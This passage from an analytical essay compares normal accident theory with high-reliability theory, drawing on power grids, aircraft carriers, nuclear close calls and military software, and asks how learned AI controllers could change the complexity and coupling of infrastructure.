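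independent paths = links − elements + 2

Four elements connected in a chain have three links and one path. If the same four elements have seven links, there are five paths, so a person watching can be surprised in more ways.

To see whether the metrics matched what people experience, Sammarco had 32 volunteers operate a simulated controller for office lights. Each did three sets of tasks on a simpler and a more complex version, in one of two orders, and rated how predictable, observable and usable each version was. He excluded four people's data as unreliable. In the first set of tasks, the median predictability rating was 4.4 out of 5 for the simpler version and 2.4 for the more complex one. Five of the 15 metrics passed his threshold for correlation with the ratings. The strongest correlation was 0.54, for a variant of cyclomatic complexity.

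So it is possible to measure something close to interactive complexity, at least in a small system. But the volunteers rated a light controller, and the study included no accidents. Sammarco's metrics cover only three of the 13 attributes he took from Perrow. All three concern linearity, so the metrics leave out coupling. He acknowledged that they can't predict outcomes and may not apply to other systems or to people who aren't engineers.

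### Does a bigger grid fail more?

Power grids offer a larger test, in which blackouts count as the accidents. Mazur and Metcalfe compared three US grids in 2012 and found no relation between size and reliability. If Perrow were right, one might expect the larger grids to be less reliable, because the risk of a catastrophic failure would outweigh the benefits of being connected.

Brown objects that their data covered only 2007 to 2010, which left out the 2003 blackout. This is a strong objection, because the two major Northeast blackouts she names, in 1965 and 2003, were 38 years apart. If such events happen at random about that often, a three-year window has only about an 8 percent chance of including one. Three grids are also a very small sample for finding a relation. And size isn't one of Perrow's two variables. A large grid divided into sections that can separate cleanly might be less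 tightly coupled than a small one.

Paul Hines and colleagues examined a longer record and found that large blackouts had not become rarer, although they should have if the reforms after each one had worked. Brown reports that the group's 2006 paper used data from 1984 to 2000 and left out blackouts caused by weather. The group later extended the finding to 2006, in a passage quoted in *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010). The finding fits Perrow's view that such accidents come from the structure of the system. But Hines and colleagues suspected that the causes were too little investment in transmission and a lack of enforceable reliability rules, which seems closer to Hopkins's view.

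The sizes of blackouts are informative too. Hines, O'Hara and colleagues, in *Cascading Failures*, found that above about 1,000 megawatts they follow a power law:

probability that a blackout reaches size S = (minimum size ÷ S)^1.2

Blackout sizes follow a power law, so a blackout ten times larger is only about 16 times less likely. If parts failed independently, very large blackouts would be practically impossible. The power law remains when natural disasters are removed from the data, so storms that break many parts at once can't fully explain it, and failures evidently make other failures more likely.

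Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras, David Newman and their collaborators took this as support for Perrow and built a model to explain it. In the model, demand grows and pushes power lines toward their limits. Engineers upgrade the lines, the upgrades allow more demand, and the grid stays close to the point where a small failure can spread. Brown reports that when the modelers tried different upgrade rules, enforcing the N-1 rule reduced the number of small outages, but no rule did better than the others at preventing large ones. The risk of large blackouts rose with the size of the grid, so growth was beneficial only up to a threshold. According to Buildings' *Is the Power Grid Too Big?* (2014), the group based a 2014 analysis on the western US grid, which has more than 16,000 nodes.

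This may be compatible with Mazur and Metcalfe. If a bigger grid has fewer small outages but a few enormous ones, it will look no worse over a few years without an enormous one, and might look better. But the threshold is a result from a model, and other researchers dispute the mechanism. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* analyzed 19 years of North American blackouts and questioned whether grids organize themselves toward a critical point. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) traced the power law to the sizes of cities, because when a section of the grid breaks away, the shortage depends mostly on the largest city in that section. This would produce the same curve without hidden interactions.

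Even if the modelers are right about cascades, they have shown only that failures depend on each other, and Perrow's theory requires more than that. Engineers know that an overloaded line can sag into a tree and shift its load to the next line. The resulting blackout is a system accident only if nobody anticipated that particular combination of failures and the operators couldn't understand it as it happened.

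### When one part is enough

Downer thinks Perrow missed a class of unavoidable accidents. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii in 1988. One flight attendant died. Because a single structure failed from metal fatigue, Perrow's scheme classifies this as a component failure accident, and therefore as preventable.

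But Boeing had tested for fatigue by pressurizing and depressurizing half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the design goal, without producing major cracks. The test section was new, dry and properly glued, whereas the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and salt water had seeped into its badly bonded joints. Tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one longer than 40 inches, the most the fail-safe design could contain. Engineers had believed that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them before they reached that length.

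Downer calls this an epistemic accident: one that happens because a technical assumption was wrong, although people had good reasons to hold it beforehand. No test can reproduce every condition that might matter, so some wrong assumptions will survive testing. He contrasts the two kinds like this:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Ordinary failures combine | A well-founded belief is wrong |
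| More likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Likely to recur? | No, the combination is a fluke | Yes, until someone corrects the belief |
| What engineers learn | Little | Something new about the technology |

Normal accidents can evidently have near-repeats, and people can learn from them. Downer suggests that the Three Mile Island plant could run for ten thousand years without repeating the exact events of its accident, but the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had much the same trouble 18 months before that accident.

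Epistemic accidents are also hard to classify, because someone must judge afterwards whether the mistaken belief was reasonable. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, argues that Fukushima was partly an epistemic accident, since the plant's flood defenses reflected the best seismology available when it was designed. He concedes that the case is weaker if we expect operators to rebuild as the science changes. Perrow blamed the same accident on the plant's management.

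### What a move on the chart would have to show

Anyone who claims that a new controller has moved a power grid toward the accident-prone quadrant should fix the boundary of the system before comparing, so that the later assessment doesn't include suppliers and software that the earlier one left out. They should also say which axis they mean.

To show that an AI controller makes a system more complex, researchers would need to find new paths by which parts affect each other, not just more parts, and evidence that people find the system harder to predict. They could give engineers a set of faults, have them write down what the system will do under the old controller and under the AI one, and then run the faults in a simulator with each. If the engineers' predictions are no less accurate for the AI controller, that would count against the claim that it adds complexity.

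The natural measure of coupling is how long people have between the first fault and serious harm, compared with how long they need to respond. Spare capacity and substitutes also matter. The comparison has to use similar operating conditions because a grid's coupling changes over the day, and a controller that looks safe at 3 a.m. may leave no slack on a hot afternoon. Brown notes that one power plant can easily stand in for another when demand is low, and Hines and colleagues found more blackouts at times of peak use.

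Other changes can be mistaken for movement on the chart. A utility may have added equipment or cut its maintenance budget in the same year, or its new controller may contain one wrong assumption that nobody has found yet. Downer describes this last danger. Loosening the coupling would limit the damage but would not correct the assumption.

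## The case that well-run organizations can avoid such accidents

Perrow thought that a complex, tightly coupled system needs central and local control at once, and that perhaps no organization could provide both. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that seemed to do so. Their work became high-reliability theory, an account of how some organizations run hazardous systems for long periods with very few serious failures.

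Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, started out by accepting that experience and theory both supported Perrow's idea of "normal" accidents. They were interested in the exceptions and had picked three: a California utility's management of its power grid, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers.

### Landing jets on a ship

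An aircraft lands on a carrier by catching a steel cable with a hook on its tail. Engines below the deck control how hard the cable pulls back, and sailors set each engine by hand for the weight of the incoming aircraft. If they set the weight too high, the cable can tear the hook out, and if they set it too low, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

The four engines are in separate compartments, and a separate team sets each one. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen in on the settings, and the experienced ones react at once to anything unusual. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 of these landings on the carrier *Enterprise*, requiring about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a wrong setting. At 95 percent confidence, that record rules out a risk of such a loss much above one in 83,000 per landing.

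This is impressive, but crews get constant practice at this one task because they may set the engines 600 to 1,000 times on a busy day. They get no practice at handling a strange combination of failures that occurs once in a ship's life.

Carriers also keep spare staff capacity. They have no room for duplicate departments, so the Navy trains most officers in several jobs, which lets them take over from one another in an emergency. Some teams normally work below capacity so that they can absorb the tasks of a colleague who drops out. In Perrow's terms, these arrangements loosen the coupling by adding slack and substitutes. A high-reliability organization therefore works partly by changing its system's position on Perrow's chart.

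All this requires constant training, because almost the whole crew is replaced about every forty months. When the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to people and equipment.

Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld reduced such observations to five habits in 1999. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich summarizes them for AI researchers (Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*). High-reliability organizations:

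- worry about kinds of failure they have not seen yet, study near misses, and take a long run without trouble as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough;
- resist simple explanations, and bring in people with different training to argue about what an odd event means;
- keep a few people who know the state of the whole system at all times;
- practice handling surprises, including by improvising;
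- let anyone raise an alarm and halt operations, and leave decisions to people with the relevant expertise.

### Who decides

The last habit is the theory's answer to Perrow's dilemma. A carrier's formal hierarchy is steep, but during flight operations authority moves to whoever is closest to the problem. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to suspend flights immediately, without asking a superior. Nobody punishes a sailor who turns out to be wrong. Officers plan the next day's flights mostly by arguing with one another, and a senior officer gives an order only when they cannot agree.

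Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described a similar pattern in air traffic control in 1991. In quiet periods the staff work as an ordinary bureaucracy. When traffic builds up, colleagues gather around the busiest controllers to help them watch it, and supervisors help instead of giving orders. In emergencies, the staff take on another set of rehearsed roles. Central and local control can coexist because they apply at different times, and because shared training makes people acting separately likely to do compatible things.

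This only partly answers Perrow. Stopping flights needs little coordination, and a needless stop usually causes only a delay, since aircraft can circle or divert. At Three Mile Island, stopping the reactor was not enough, and the operators had the authority to act but didn't know which action was safe. Moving authority to the front line helps most when someone there can recognize trouble and knows a safe response.

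The organizations studied may also be easier to run safely than they look. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues object in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that air traffic control and peacetime aircraft carriers are both loosely coupled by design. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft miles apart so that there is time to correct a mistake. The original researchers also studied parts of organizations, such as flight operations, and *Organizing for Reliability* cautions that these may not represent the whole.

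Good habits can disappear quickly too. In 2001 the US submarine *Greeneville* struck and sank a Japanese fisheries training ship while surfacing, killing nine people. Two crew members whose jobs required them to question the commander's actions had not done so. A newsletter on patient safety, APSF (2003), describes a culture of high reliability that became one of low reliability "in a matter of hours".

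### The California control room

Power grids are a more relevant test of the theory. After California restructured its electricity industry, a new body, the California Independent System Operator (ISO), ran most of the high-voltage grid but owned no power plants and depended on companies that competed with one another. When supplies ran short in 2000 and 2001, the ISO ordered utilities to cut off groups of customers in turn, and the crisis became famous for these rolling blackouts.

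The blackouts were much smaller than their reputation suggests. In *Systems that Should Have Failed*, de Bruijne and van Eeten count 27 hours of blackouts over eight days. The lost electricity came to no more than an hour's supply for the state's homes, which was within the utilities' normal range before restructuring.

The political scientists Paul Schulman and Emery Roe studied the ISO's control room for years and brought that work together in *High Reliability Management*. Their explanation contrasts the grid with a nuclear plant, which gets steady results by keeping its inputs steady. Guards control who enters, and the plant runs at constant output regardless of demand. Standard procedures work well there because the situations are similar. Grid operators can't control the weather, a fire under a distant line or the demand for air conditioning, so they have to vary what they do to keep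 the output steady.

*A control room metric for evaluating success and failure* (2017), which builds on this fieldwork, describes four ways of working that operators move between as conditions change.

| Mode | Conditions | What operators do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just-in-case | Routine, with many options | Explore options in advance |
| Just-in-time | Unstable, with options still available | Invent or improvise a response |
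| Just-for-now | Unstable, with few options | Use quick fixes, at high risk |
| Just-this-way | Emergency, with options nearly gone | Impose one plan on everyone |

Decisions in the same control room can therefore be local and improvised one hour and strictly centralized the next. A rolling blackout is an example of centralized control, in which operators order a small outage to avoid a large, uncontrolled one. On a Saturday in August 2020, the ISO had already lost about 1,000 megawatts of wind power when a generator dropped another 400 at around 6:15 p.m. Greentech Media's *How California has escaped more rolling blackouts this week* reports that the operators ordered cuts of 470 megawatts ten minutes later and ended them after about half an hour.

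On this account, reliability depends on operators' skill at recognizing patterns and on a stock of options, such as spare generators or a different route for the power. A design cannot fully supply either. Recognizing patterns takes both knowledge of how the grid should work and experience of how it actually works. For the operators, a crisis begins when they start to lose either the skill or the options, possibly well before any customer loses power. The researchers even argue that complexity and tight coupling can help, because a grid with more connections offers more ways to respond.

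That last claim conflicts directly with Perrow, and the California crisis is only weak evidence for it. The operators had to deal with wild swings in supply, but they knew the basic problem was too little available power. Perrow was concerned with situations that operators misread. The fieldwork shows that skilled people can manage a volatile grid, but not that they can recognize a hidden interaction in time.

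### When many firms share the work

De Bruijne and van Eeten argue that, under both theories, splitting an infrastructure among many firms should have made it less reliable. Perrow's followers would expect more unplanned interactions, and high-reliability researchers would expect problems without a single organization in firm control of its equipment. Yet the California ISO and KPN Mobile, a Dutch telephone company, both coped. Between 1996 and 2001 KPN's customers increased sevenfold and its services sixfold, but incidents that affected customers rose by only 50 percent.

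Telephone incidents per customer fell by almost four-fifths, but one incident on the larger network could cut off far more people. A count of incidents can't show whether the worst possible failure grew.

De Bruijne and van Eeten found that when long-range plans stopped working, staff solved more problems at the last minute. They relied more on experience than procedure, and more on informal deals than official channels. Operators had to learn when not to follow the rules. As a result, California's grid ran closer to its limits, with more overloaded lines, and the organizations gradually redefined what counted as reliable. In the later book *Reliability and Risk*, Roe and Schulman find that infrastructures that depend on each other are precarious in ways that existing theories don't explain.

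### Nuclear close calls

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified records on US nuclear weapons. These weapons should have been a favorable case for high-reliability theory, because none had detonated by accident and the armed forces met most of the theory's requirements as listed in *High reliability organizations* (2019), including backups, a strong culture and constant training. If high-reliability theory was right, Sagan could expect few serious near misses and evidence that people had learned from them. If Perrow was right, he could expect unforeseen interactions, backups that caused new problems, and organizations that misreported their failures.

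He found many close calls. On October 28, 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. Officers worked out only after no explosion followed that someone had been running a test tape of an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979 training data again reached the live warning system, and the United States began to prepare its retaliation before anyone found the mistake. Simulated attack data contributed to both false alarms, 17 years apart, which suggests that the organization did not learn well from near misses.

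But nobody launched a weapon either time. As Leveson and colleagues point out, readers can take Sagan's cases as evidence of luck or of strong defenses. Which reading is better depends on what stopped each event. The 1962 event stopped partly because the predicted explosion did not happen, which would have been too late if anyone had been ready to retaliate before the expected impact. This case therefore suggests luck more than strong defenses. Sagan did not soften his view. In a review of *On the Brink*, a later book on nuclear accidents, he wrote that US policy too often seemed to assume that accidents would not happen.

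A common reply is that the two theories answer different questions. Perrow asked whether anyone can eliminate system accidents from certain kinds of system, while the Berkeley group asked why some organizations have so few accidents. Brown calls the conclusions different but "not mutually exclusive", which is correct but doesn't settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A tenfold reduction in blackouts would be worthwhile for a power company even if Perrow is right that some are unavoidable, but with nuclear weapons even the few remaining accidents may be unacceptable.

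The two sides still disagree about some facts, such as whether backups help and whether organizations learn honestly from their mistakes. The record on learning is too mixed to assume that a company will learn just because it has adopted the right vocabulary.

### Faults that arrive with the software

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that both theories start too late in a system's life. He traces military software accidents to contracts and design decisions made years before anyone used the system. The US military usually bought software by fixing the requirements first, then designing, building and testing in sequence. Operators gave feedback near the end, when changes were expensive.

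Ding's clearest example is from the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but had not made it a priority because they doubted anyone would run the system for so long. Ding concludes that this was not a normal accident, because people understood the cause, and that better habits in the Army could not have prevented it.

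Perrow would call this case a component failure accident, a kind he never claimed to explain. It is a bigger problem for high-reliability theory, because a crew can't be trained to handle a fault that only the supplier knows about. Ding makes the same point about the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew had reported the airliner as a descending attacker, although it was climbing. An engineer who worked on the ship's combat system had fought unsuccessfully for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending.

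A defender of high-reliability theory could count suppliers as part of the organization, so that the habit of studying small failures would extend to them. The delayed warning before Three Mile Island supports this, as does Ding's example from the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Flights overloaded the Air Force's planning software, and programmers in contact with its users fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that one success in a 17-day operation doesn't establish safety over years. The stakes were also lower than with a weapon, and he doubts that constant updates would suit nuclear command and control.

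### Do the conditions survive automation?

Operators in California's control room have already experienced something similar to the arrival of AI. *Transitioning to Autonomy* (Schulman, 2015) describes two software systems that took over work from them. Both systems used optimization and written rules, so they should have been easier to follow than a learned controller.

The first system, introduced in 2004, looked for the cheapest adjustment to the power plants every five minutes. One early error was an instruction for 5 million megawatts, more than a hundred times what the whole state uses. Operators could spot that, but later errors were subtler, and they could no longer follow the logic of some instructions. They coped by entering biased demand forecasts to push the software toward the answer they wanted. A later, larger system handled about 3,000 pricing points and left less spare capacity,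 and one operator complained that it "squeezes every megawatt out of the system".

In Perrow's terms, the first change made the grid more complex for its operators, and the second also tightened the coupling. Schulman reports operators' comments but does not compare outages before and after, so the size of the effect is unknown. The operators made the new system work, as high-reliability researchers would expect, but they said it took far too much of their attention.

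Aircraft carrier crews keep their technology stable, adopting new equipment only after some unit has demonstrated an improvement in the field. In the 1980s they still logged radar data with grease pencils. A learned controller can meet this standard if its owner freezes the control rule and tests each new version at one site first. A controller that keeps adapting in service can't meet it in the same way, because its behavior may come to differ from what was tested. California introduced its larger system all at once, and Schulman warns that doing so makes it impossible to withdraw the parts that go wrong.

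**Deep operator knowledge.** Dietterich wants AI systems whose structure people can understand and whose behavior they can predict. He also proposes that a system combine several different models, so that one model's error matters less. It would also track what it and each operator are good at, so that it can send a problem to the right person. These aims are sensible, but his short note reports no trial of them. Models trained on the same records may also make the same errors, and operators who mostly watch a machine may lose the skill that made them worth consulting.

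**Learning from near misses.** Carrier crews don't document wrong settings that someone corrects in time, so the Navy loses a record of its most common near misses. Automation could do better, because software can log every reading and command. But a controller that corrects for a failing part can also hide the failure until it can no longer compensate, so the log has to show how much the controller was correcting as well as whether the result was acceptable. After a near miss, engineers can rewrite a bad line in a procedure, but they may have to retrain a learned controller and then check that its behavior hasn't changed in other situations.

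A deckhand on an aircraft carrier has the authority to halt landings, but halting a power grid causes a blackout. The equivalent for an AI-managed grid is the authority to switch off the AI and return to an older form of control, which works only if the older form is ready and people can still use it. Switching to a backup can itself be dangerous. In 2017 the commander of the US destroyer *John S. McCain* put its navigation system into backup mode, which removed safeguards and let several stations take over the steering. The crew lost track of who controlled what, and the ship hit a tanker, killing ten sailors.

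Dietterich would also give the AI authority to halt operations when it detected signs such as complacency or overconfidence in the human team. The difficulty is false alarms. He reports that when police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events, 2,451 of 2,685 alarms (91 percent) were false. Officers can check a match before acting on it, but an AI that halted grid operations on such unreliable alarms would soon be a hazard itself. On a grid, it would be safer for the AI to call in a second person.

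Dietterich's other, stricter rule is that people should not deploy AI where the organization around it cannot achieve high reliability. Schulman gives a way to apply this to particular tasks. He expects automation to improve reliability where there are few things to control, conditions vary little, and both action and feedback are fast, but to add risk where there are many variables and people need experience to predict what the system will do. By that test, a battery that steadies the grid's frequency is a good candidate for automatic control, while dispatch during a heat wave needs software that slows some of its actions enough for operators to judge them.

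## What complexity and coupling mean for a controller that learns

Perrow's chart does not include software. Several researchers have since tried to place AI on it, and they tend to put it near the nuclear plant or expect it to end up there. Whether they are right depends on what the chart's two axes, complexity and coupling, mean for a controller that learns its rule from data.

### Four attempts to extend the theory

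In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, Maas (2018) treats opacity as a form of complexity and speed as a form of coupling. Nobody can anticipate every situation an AI system will meet, and the system acts too fast for a supervisor to stop an error from spreading. He concludes that many uses of AI may be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power. He adds that people may not know what a near miss looks like in an opaque system, so they may get few warnings.

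The weakest premise in this argument is that speed amounts to tight coupling. A controller can recalculate a building's heating a thousand times a second and still leave hours of slack, because the building cools slowly. A fast battery that steadies a grid's frequency can even give operators more time. Maas partly allows for this by exempting decisions that slow human organizations carry out, such as prison sentences, because people have time to spot mistakes.

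Alan Chan's 2021 paper on "normal accidents" and AI, which Reason's *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA* quotes and summarizes, begins with problems in the data. Designers choose what an AI system measures and may discover only after an accident that they left out something important. The instruments may also be faulty, as at Three Mile Island. Chan thinks the risk is greatest when complex, tightly coupled AI operates inside an organization that is also complex and tightly coupled.

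His argument is less convincing when he claims that AI tends to make any system that uses it more complex and more tightly coupled. Reason's example is a supply-chain program that keeps no reserve stock because its only goal is to maximize output. But the goal causes the tight coupling, and the same software would produce a looser chain if the company required a minimum stock.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, add two properties to Perrow's complexity and coupling. The first is availability, since almost anyone can download and run an AI model, while few people can build a reactor. The second is incompleteness. A nuclear plant that worked 80 percent of the time would be unacceptable, but developers release AI systems that work only up to some level of accuracy, and often less well on unfamiliar data.

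Availability and incompleteness both matter, but neither is a third axis comparable to complexity and coupling. Availability raises the number of systems in use, and so the number of accidents, without making any one system more dangerous. Incompleteness mostly makes component failures more likely. The weakest premise is the one about complexity, since the main evidence for it is that the language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training).

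*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) turns normal accident theory into a scoring system. It rates coupling and complexity on three levels each and uses a table to convert the ratings into a risk of system accident. It rates a robot vacuum cleaner as medium risk, with at most about $200 of damage, but a footnote reports that a similar robot tangled itself in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person.

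Their remedy is the doubtful part. For any system of medium risk or higher, they recommend adding central control around the AI to make the system both simpler and more loosely coupled. But they also write that centralization reduces complexity and increases coupling, so following their advice could make a system more tightly coupled.

### A complex part is not a complex system

Perrow's interactive complexity lies in how components affect each other, so it can't be measured by counting a model's parameters, which shows only how complex that one component is. Suppose a model with 175 billion parameters only sets one heater, and a separate switch cuts the power if the room gets too hot. The model may fail in bizarre ways, but it can affect the rest of the building only through the heater, and the switch limits the damage the heater can do.

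Opacity still matters, because two of Perrow's eight features of complex systems are indirect information and limited understanding. Nobody can fully predict the behavior of equipment that depends on an unpredictable controller. Bianchi and colleagues give an example from machine translation. Older programs worked in separate steps, with checks between them to catch errors. A single neural network now does the whole job, so there are fewer parts but also fewer places to catch a mistake.

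A learned controller can also add connections. A generator's governor reads one frequency and adjusts one machine, so 100 governors have 100 paths from a measurement to an action. A controller that reads 1,000 measurements and sets all 100 machines could have 100,000 paths. Most of these may be weak, but the owner may not know which ones matter in unusual conditions. This is what Perrow meant by interactive complexity, and it doesn't depend on how many parameters the controller has.

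The parameters could also be counted as parts, and they certainly interact. Perrow conceded that people could argue "interminably" over where a part ends and a subsystem begins (quoted in Williams and Yampolskiy). For infrastructure, the most useful place to draw the line is where the output leaves the controller, because engineers can put a limit, a delay or an off switch there, which they can't easily do inside a neural network.

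### Two controllers with nothing broken

Interaction can cause trouble even when every part works as designed. A controller that corrects 110 percent of any error it measures overshoots slightly, but the error soon dies away. If someone installs a second, identical controller on the same equipment without telling the first one's designer, each measures the full error and together they correct 220 percent of it, so every correction leaves a larger error in the opposite direction.

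| | Starting error | After one step | After two steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One controller | 100 | −10 | 1 |
| Two controllers | 100 | −120 | 144 |

The rule behind the table is:

next error = (1 − total correction) × current error

The error shrinks only if the total correction is between 0 and 200 percent of the error. Each controller would pass a test on its own, but together they make the error grow until something else stops it.

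*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies safety engineering to AI, makes the general point that accidents can occur even when no component has failed. This case still fits Perrow's definition, which requires several failures, because he counted design among the places where failures start, and both designers wrongly assumed that their controller would work alone.

An engineer who knew about both controllers could solve the problem by setting each to 55 percent. The example would count as a system accident only if nobody had realized that the two acted on the same quantity and the operators couldn't work it out in time. This is plausible on a grid, where a utility, a battery owner and a data center may buy their controllers separately.

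Separate tests would have revealed both 110 percent figures, and to predict the interaction, engineers would then have needed to know only that the controllers shared a target. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that safety tests of single agents cannot predict what happens when agents interact. The claim is closer to the truth for learned controllers, whose correction may be 60 percent on a mild day and 130 percent in a heat wave. Engineers would need to test them together under many conditions.

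*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, expresses the same idea as a formula:

total risk = sum of individual risks + sum of pairwise interactions + higher-order interactions

With ten agents there are ten individual risks but 90 pairwise terms, because A's effect on B may differ from B's effect on A. The formula is useful for keeping track of these terms, but it doesn't give their sizes. The framework also proposes dividing agents into isolated cells, so that a cascade can't spread beyond one cell. On a grid, separating the software wouldn't be enough, because the two controllers above never exchange messages and interact only through the equipment they both adjust.

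Agents that do exchange messages can pass errors on directly. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how one agent's output becomes the next one's input, producing chains of mistaken reasoning that people find hard to detect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists such propagation, along with poor coordination, as a problem even when one organization runs all the agents. In their earlier essay, Bianchi and colleagues thought AI was not yet tightly coupled because few systems connected one model to another, but that reassurance is now out of date. The newer works mostly classify possible failures and don't measure how often they occur in infrastructure.

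The best-known real case is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and then largely recovered the same afternoon. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, attribute the crash to the trading algorithms of competing firms and warn that unexpected interactions could do more harm as algorithms take on a wider range of actions.

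The flash crash is good evidence that automated systems can produce a result none of their owners wanted. It is weaker evidence about learning, because programs with fixed rules can interact this way too. The crash also happened among competitors, whereas Maas suggests that infrastructure may be safer than a battlefield because everyone involved wants it to work. Shared goals do help people exchange warnings, but the two controllers in the example also had the same goal.

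### When the rule changes

A learned controller's place on the chart can move after installation, and how easily it moves depends on when the controller's rule can change.

| Type of controller | When the rule changes | What an old test still describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | Never in service | The same controller, perhaps in changed surroundings |
| Periodically retrained | With each new version | Only the version that engineers tested |
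| Continuously learning | At any time | The controller as it was on the day of the test |

Suppose two controllers each correct 90 percent of an error. Together they correct 180 percent, which is safe. Then a valve wears out and delivers only 78 percent of the flow that one controller commands. If that controller is frozen, its actual correction falls to about 70 percent and the system still settles. If it learns continuously, it raises its commands until it is correcting 90 percent again, so nobody notices the worn valve.

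Now a technician replaces the valve. The learning controller's commands suddenly correct 115 percent of the error, which brings the total correction to 205 percent. An error of 100 becomes −105 and then about 110, so a sensible repair has started a growing oscillation. The controller may learn to restore stability, but only if it does so before the swings damage something or trip the protection.

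Engineers encountered a version of this problem in practice in the 1970s and 1980s. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "bursting", in which an adaptive controller ran smoothly for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then settled down again. Such a controller keeps estimating how the equipment responds. During steady operation, the readings contain too little information for a good estimate, so the estimate drifts until the controller becomes unstable. The resulting oscillation provides the missing information, so the estimate improves and the controller becomes stable again.

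A long quiet period therefore did not prove that the system was safe, because the quiet let the estimate go wrong. An operator who had never seen bursting would have found it incomprehensible. But engineers eventually explained it and found ways to reduce it, which counts against any claim that such interactions must stay hidden forever.

Several learning controllers are harder to analyze than one because each is part of the others' environment. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) compares cascades among AI agents with those in power grids, and notes that agents may adapt, which makes them harder to predict and control. What one controller has learned about another can also go out of date. Critch and Krueger describe a partial fix that Foerster and colleagues tried in 2017. They labeled each stored experience with when it occurred in training, so that a learner would not confuse its partners'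 old behavior with their current behavior.

Freezing the rule avoids most of these problems, but a frozen controller can't adjust when the grid gains new batteries or loses an old power plant, and its training data slowly becomes less relevant. Periodic retraining is a reasonable compromise if engineers test each version alongside the other controllers it will operate with. Updating many controllers at once would make it hard to tell which change caused a problem. For a controller that keeps learning, the safest arrangement is a fixed limit outside the part that learns, such as a cap on how much it may correct in one step.

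### Can one AI be both central and local?

Perrow doubted that an organization could combine central and local control, largely because of the limits of people. An AI system might receive every measurement on a grid and set every device within a fraction of a second.

This resembles a method that Critch and Krueger call centralized training with decentralized execution. Several units learn together and then act separately, much as a carrier's crew relies on shared training. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained such a group in 2016, and across four tasks it did better with limited communication than with none or with full connection between units. That is encouraging for a grid, whose communication links can be slow or fail. But Critch and Krueger found no design that worked well everywhere, and no rigorous theory of how such units should coordinate.

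Even a very capable central AI is limited to the data from its sensors. At Three Mile Island it would have received the same misleading valve signal as the operators, and no reading of the water level in the core. It might have compared the other clues faster than the operators did. But Perrow wanted local judgement for situations the rule-writers had not imagined, and a learned rule is least reliable in conditions unlike those in its training.

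A shared model also creates a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables parts that were supposed to fail independently. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that when institutions depend on the same models, their failures may become correlated. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a related problem, "strong coupling", in which agents are so close and similar that bad patterns spread faster among them. Strong coupling differs from Perrow's tight coupling because identical controllers can make the same mistake even where there is plenty of slack.

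Suppose ten controllers each have a 1 percent chance of misjudging a storm. If their errors are independent, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one gets it wrong, but almost no chance that all ten do. If they are copies of one model with similar readings, the chance of any error is only about 1 percent, but all ten then make it together, which is much worse than a single controller's error.

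Maas recommends using varied AI designs for this reason. Variety limits shared mistakes, but it brings back the risk that two controllers will correct the same error without accounting for each other. A single central controller can avoid this because it can calculate the total correction itself. Utilities would therefore have to choose between a central controller that can make the same mistake everywhere and several controllers that can interfere with each other.

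Handing control back to people doesn't remove the problem either. Critch and Krueger point out that a shutdown procedure may be safe for one AI system but unsafe for many at once, just as a hospital can spare one sick doctor but not all of them. If every controller on a grid returned control to the operators whenever conditions looked unfamiliar, the operators could have to make all of their hardest decisions in the same minute during a severe storm.

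## Where AI control places grids, logistics and networks

The chart in *Accidents, Normal* includes power grids but not supply chains or communication networks. It classes grids as tightly coupled and apparently linear, like dams rather than nuclear plants. If that placement was right, a typical blackout is a component failure accident. AI control could make a grid's interactions complex enough to move it into the accident-prone quadrant, or it could loosen the coupling.

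### Power grids before AI

Grids have little slack. As Brown notes, storing electricity has rarely been worth the cost, though batteries have begun to change this. Another plant or route can substitute for one that fails, but only while the lines have spare capacity. The time available to respond ranges from a fraction of a second for a short circuit to minutes for an overloaded line.

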